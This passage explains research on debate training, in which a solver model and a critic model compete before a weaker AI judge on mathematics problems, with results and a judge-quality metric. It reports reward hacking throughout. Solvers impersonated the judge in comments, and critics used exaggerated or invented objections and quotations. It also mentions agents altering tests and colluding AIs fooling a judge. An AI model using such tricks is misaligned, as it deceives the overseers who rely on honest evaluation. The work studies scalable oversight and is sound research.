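2. The same model, with different instructions, acts as the critic. It sees the written solution but not the private reasoning, and writes a short critique.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique. It decides whether the final answer is right, and does this eight separate times.
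4. The solver's reward is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic gets the remainder, so the two rewards add up to one.
5. Training makes well-rewarded responses more likely in both roles. The judge never changes.

If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Some invented votes show how the critic changes what the solver learns:

| Solver's answer | What the critic does | Votes for the solver | Solver's reward | Critic's reward |
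|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Raises a minor objection | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Misses the mistake | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Wrong | Points out the mistake | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The solver receives a higher reward for the wrong answer in the second row than for the right answer in the first, so training would encourage whatever made the wrong answer convincing. In the third row, the critic causes the solver to lose that reward and receives most of it instead.

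The researchers knew the correct answers but, in debate training, used them only to measure progress. They compared debate with training in which the judge scored the solver's work without a critic, and with training that rewarded the solver for matching the correct answer. The last method shows roughly the best result they could hope for. At the start, the judge was slightly better at solving the problems than the model in training, but the model soon overtook it.

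On problems held back from training, peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the correct answers as the reward. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two, or 2.1 of 4.7 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had a higher peak than training without a critic at 99.87%. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. It is also based on only four training runs with a critic and three without.

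The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, accuracy declined while the judge's rewards kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its best is much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

The solver trained without a critic found crude ways to win, such as adding comments to its solutions in which it posed as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained against a critic didn't develop the same tricks, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

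Slower learning may explain part of debate's advantage. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A model that learns more slowly will take longer to discover how to fool its judge. Training without a critic at the same slow pace would show how much of the delay the critic caused.

### How the researchers measured the judge

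Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. The MCC is 1 if the judge accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and negative if it tends to accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

In the notation for a yes/no decision, where the solver is right with probability *p* and the judge accepts a share *a* of right answers and rejects a share *r* of wrong ones,

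MCC = (*a* + *r* − 1) × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *q*(1 − *q*)],

where *q* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. The first part is zero when the judge is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one.

When most answers are right, MCC shows a judge's decline much more clearly than the share of correct verdicts does. For example, if a solver gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, a judge that accepts 630 of the right answers and 90 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61, and 84% of its verdicts are correct. If the solver learns to fool it, the judge might accept 690 of the right answers and 270 of the wrong ones. Its MCC would then fall to 0.20, while its share of correct verdicts would fall only to 72%.

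Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer.

### The critic also learns to fool the judge

These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early tests without a limit, its critiques became much longer. The judge tended to favour longer arguments, so the critic soon won almost every case and accuracy collapsed. The critic also had an advantage because it went second and could adapt its attack to what the solver had already written.

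The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalized longer ones. This kept the contest balanced, but the critic still used bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors. In most runs it had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. Agreeing would have helped the solver win, which left little or no reward for the critic.

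Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept a critic that lies, because they plan to discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Accepting such a critic makes sense as long as the judge can tell a real flaw from an invented one. The 150-word limit can make this harder, because the critic may need more space to explain a subtle mistake.

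A further test suggests that the judge's ability limits the critic. The researchers trained a critic with access to the correct answers and rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved slowly, even though the model could learn to classify the solutions correctly when it gave the verdicts itself. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

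With an even weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Giving the solver an extra round to reply helped, and training with the weakened judge then produced almost the same accuracy as training with the ordinary judge and no reply. But further rounds made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests. Their critics had never been trained to win, so they may have made fewer false accusations that needed an answer.

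### Why similar experiments reached different results

In the earlier paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, models learned to argue for assigned answers to reading questions, and the accuracy of a judge that couldn't see the text rose by about four percentage points. The DeepMind team instead let the solver choose its own answer and tested whether the solver improved.

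Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics before a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with unfounded objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems than the DeepMind team, started with a model that could already solve most of them, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind team's models were more capable but still had a lot to learn in both roles.

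The two experiments had more similar results than their conclusions suggest. The solver improved in both, and the critic exploited the judge when it could. DeepMind's word limits controlled that behaviour but did not remove the incentive for it, so stronger critics might find ways to mislead a judge in 150 words.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's verdicts but did not train any models. Better verdicts are a good start, but training will steer a model toward the cases where the judge still fails. A critic that helps with ordinary answers may therefore not help with answers that a model has learned to make misleading.

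### Decisions without an answer key

Mathematics is a favourable test because a judge can often check an objection by redoing a calculation. If a critic says that a business plan underestimates a competitor, the judge may have no such way to check. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning in such cases. They say the most important open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to them.

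Yet these are the decisions for which developers most need a judge. Automatic tests can show that an agent's code runs, but not that other programmers will be able to maintain it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also worry about an agent that learns to pass its tests by altering them. A critic could point out the alteration, and the judge could check that claim against the record. Debate may therefore carry over better to the parts of an agent's work that leave evidence than to matters of taste or strategy.

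Mathematics was harder than other tasks in one respect. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer. So even if the judge accepted the critic's objection, it might still need to solve the problem itself. A judge that scored the quality of the reasoning could act on the objection directly.

Without correct answers, developers can't calculate the MCC, so they would also find it harder to notice when training had gone wrong. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with AI judges that reason before scoring did very well according to a stronger judge by learning to write misleading outputs. These outputs also earned high scores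 on a widely used benchmark with a different AI judge. That training didn't include a critic, so debate might have prevented some of the deception, but a high score from a second AI judge would be poor evidence that it had.

Tricks that fool a judge may also transfer easily between tasks. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the benefits of training with correct answers carried over less well to new problems, but the ability to persuade the judge declined much less. They suggest this is because the judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. A model could therefore learn a trick on a few tasks with weak supervision and use it on many others.

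Debate training also assumes that both sides are trying to win. In one test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, but it soon learned from the rewards to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They call this a mild test, because a model that had acquired a harmful goal during training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two already misaligned AIs could cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before a model is likely to do this.
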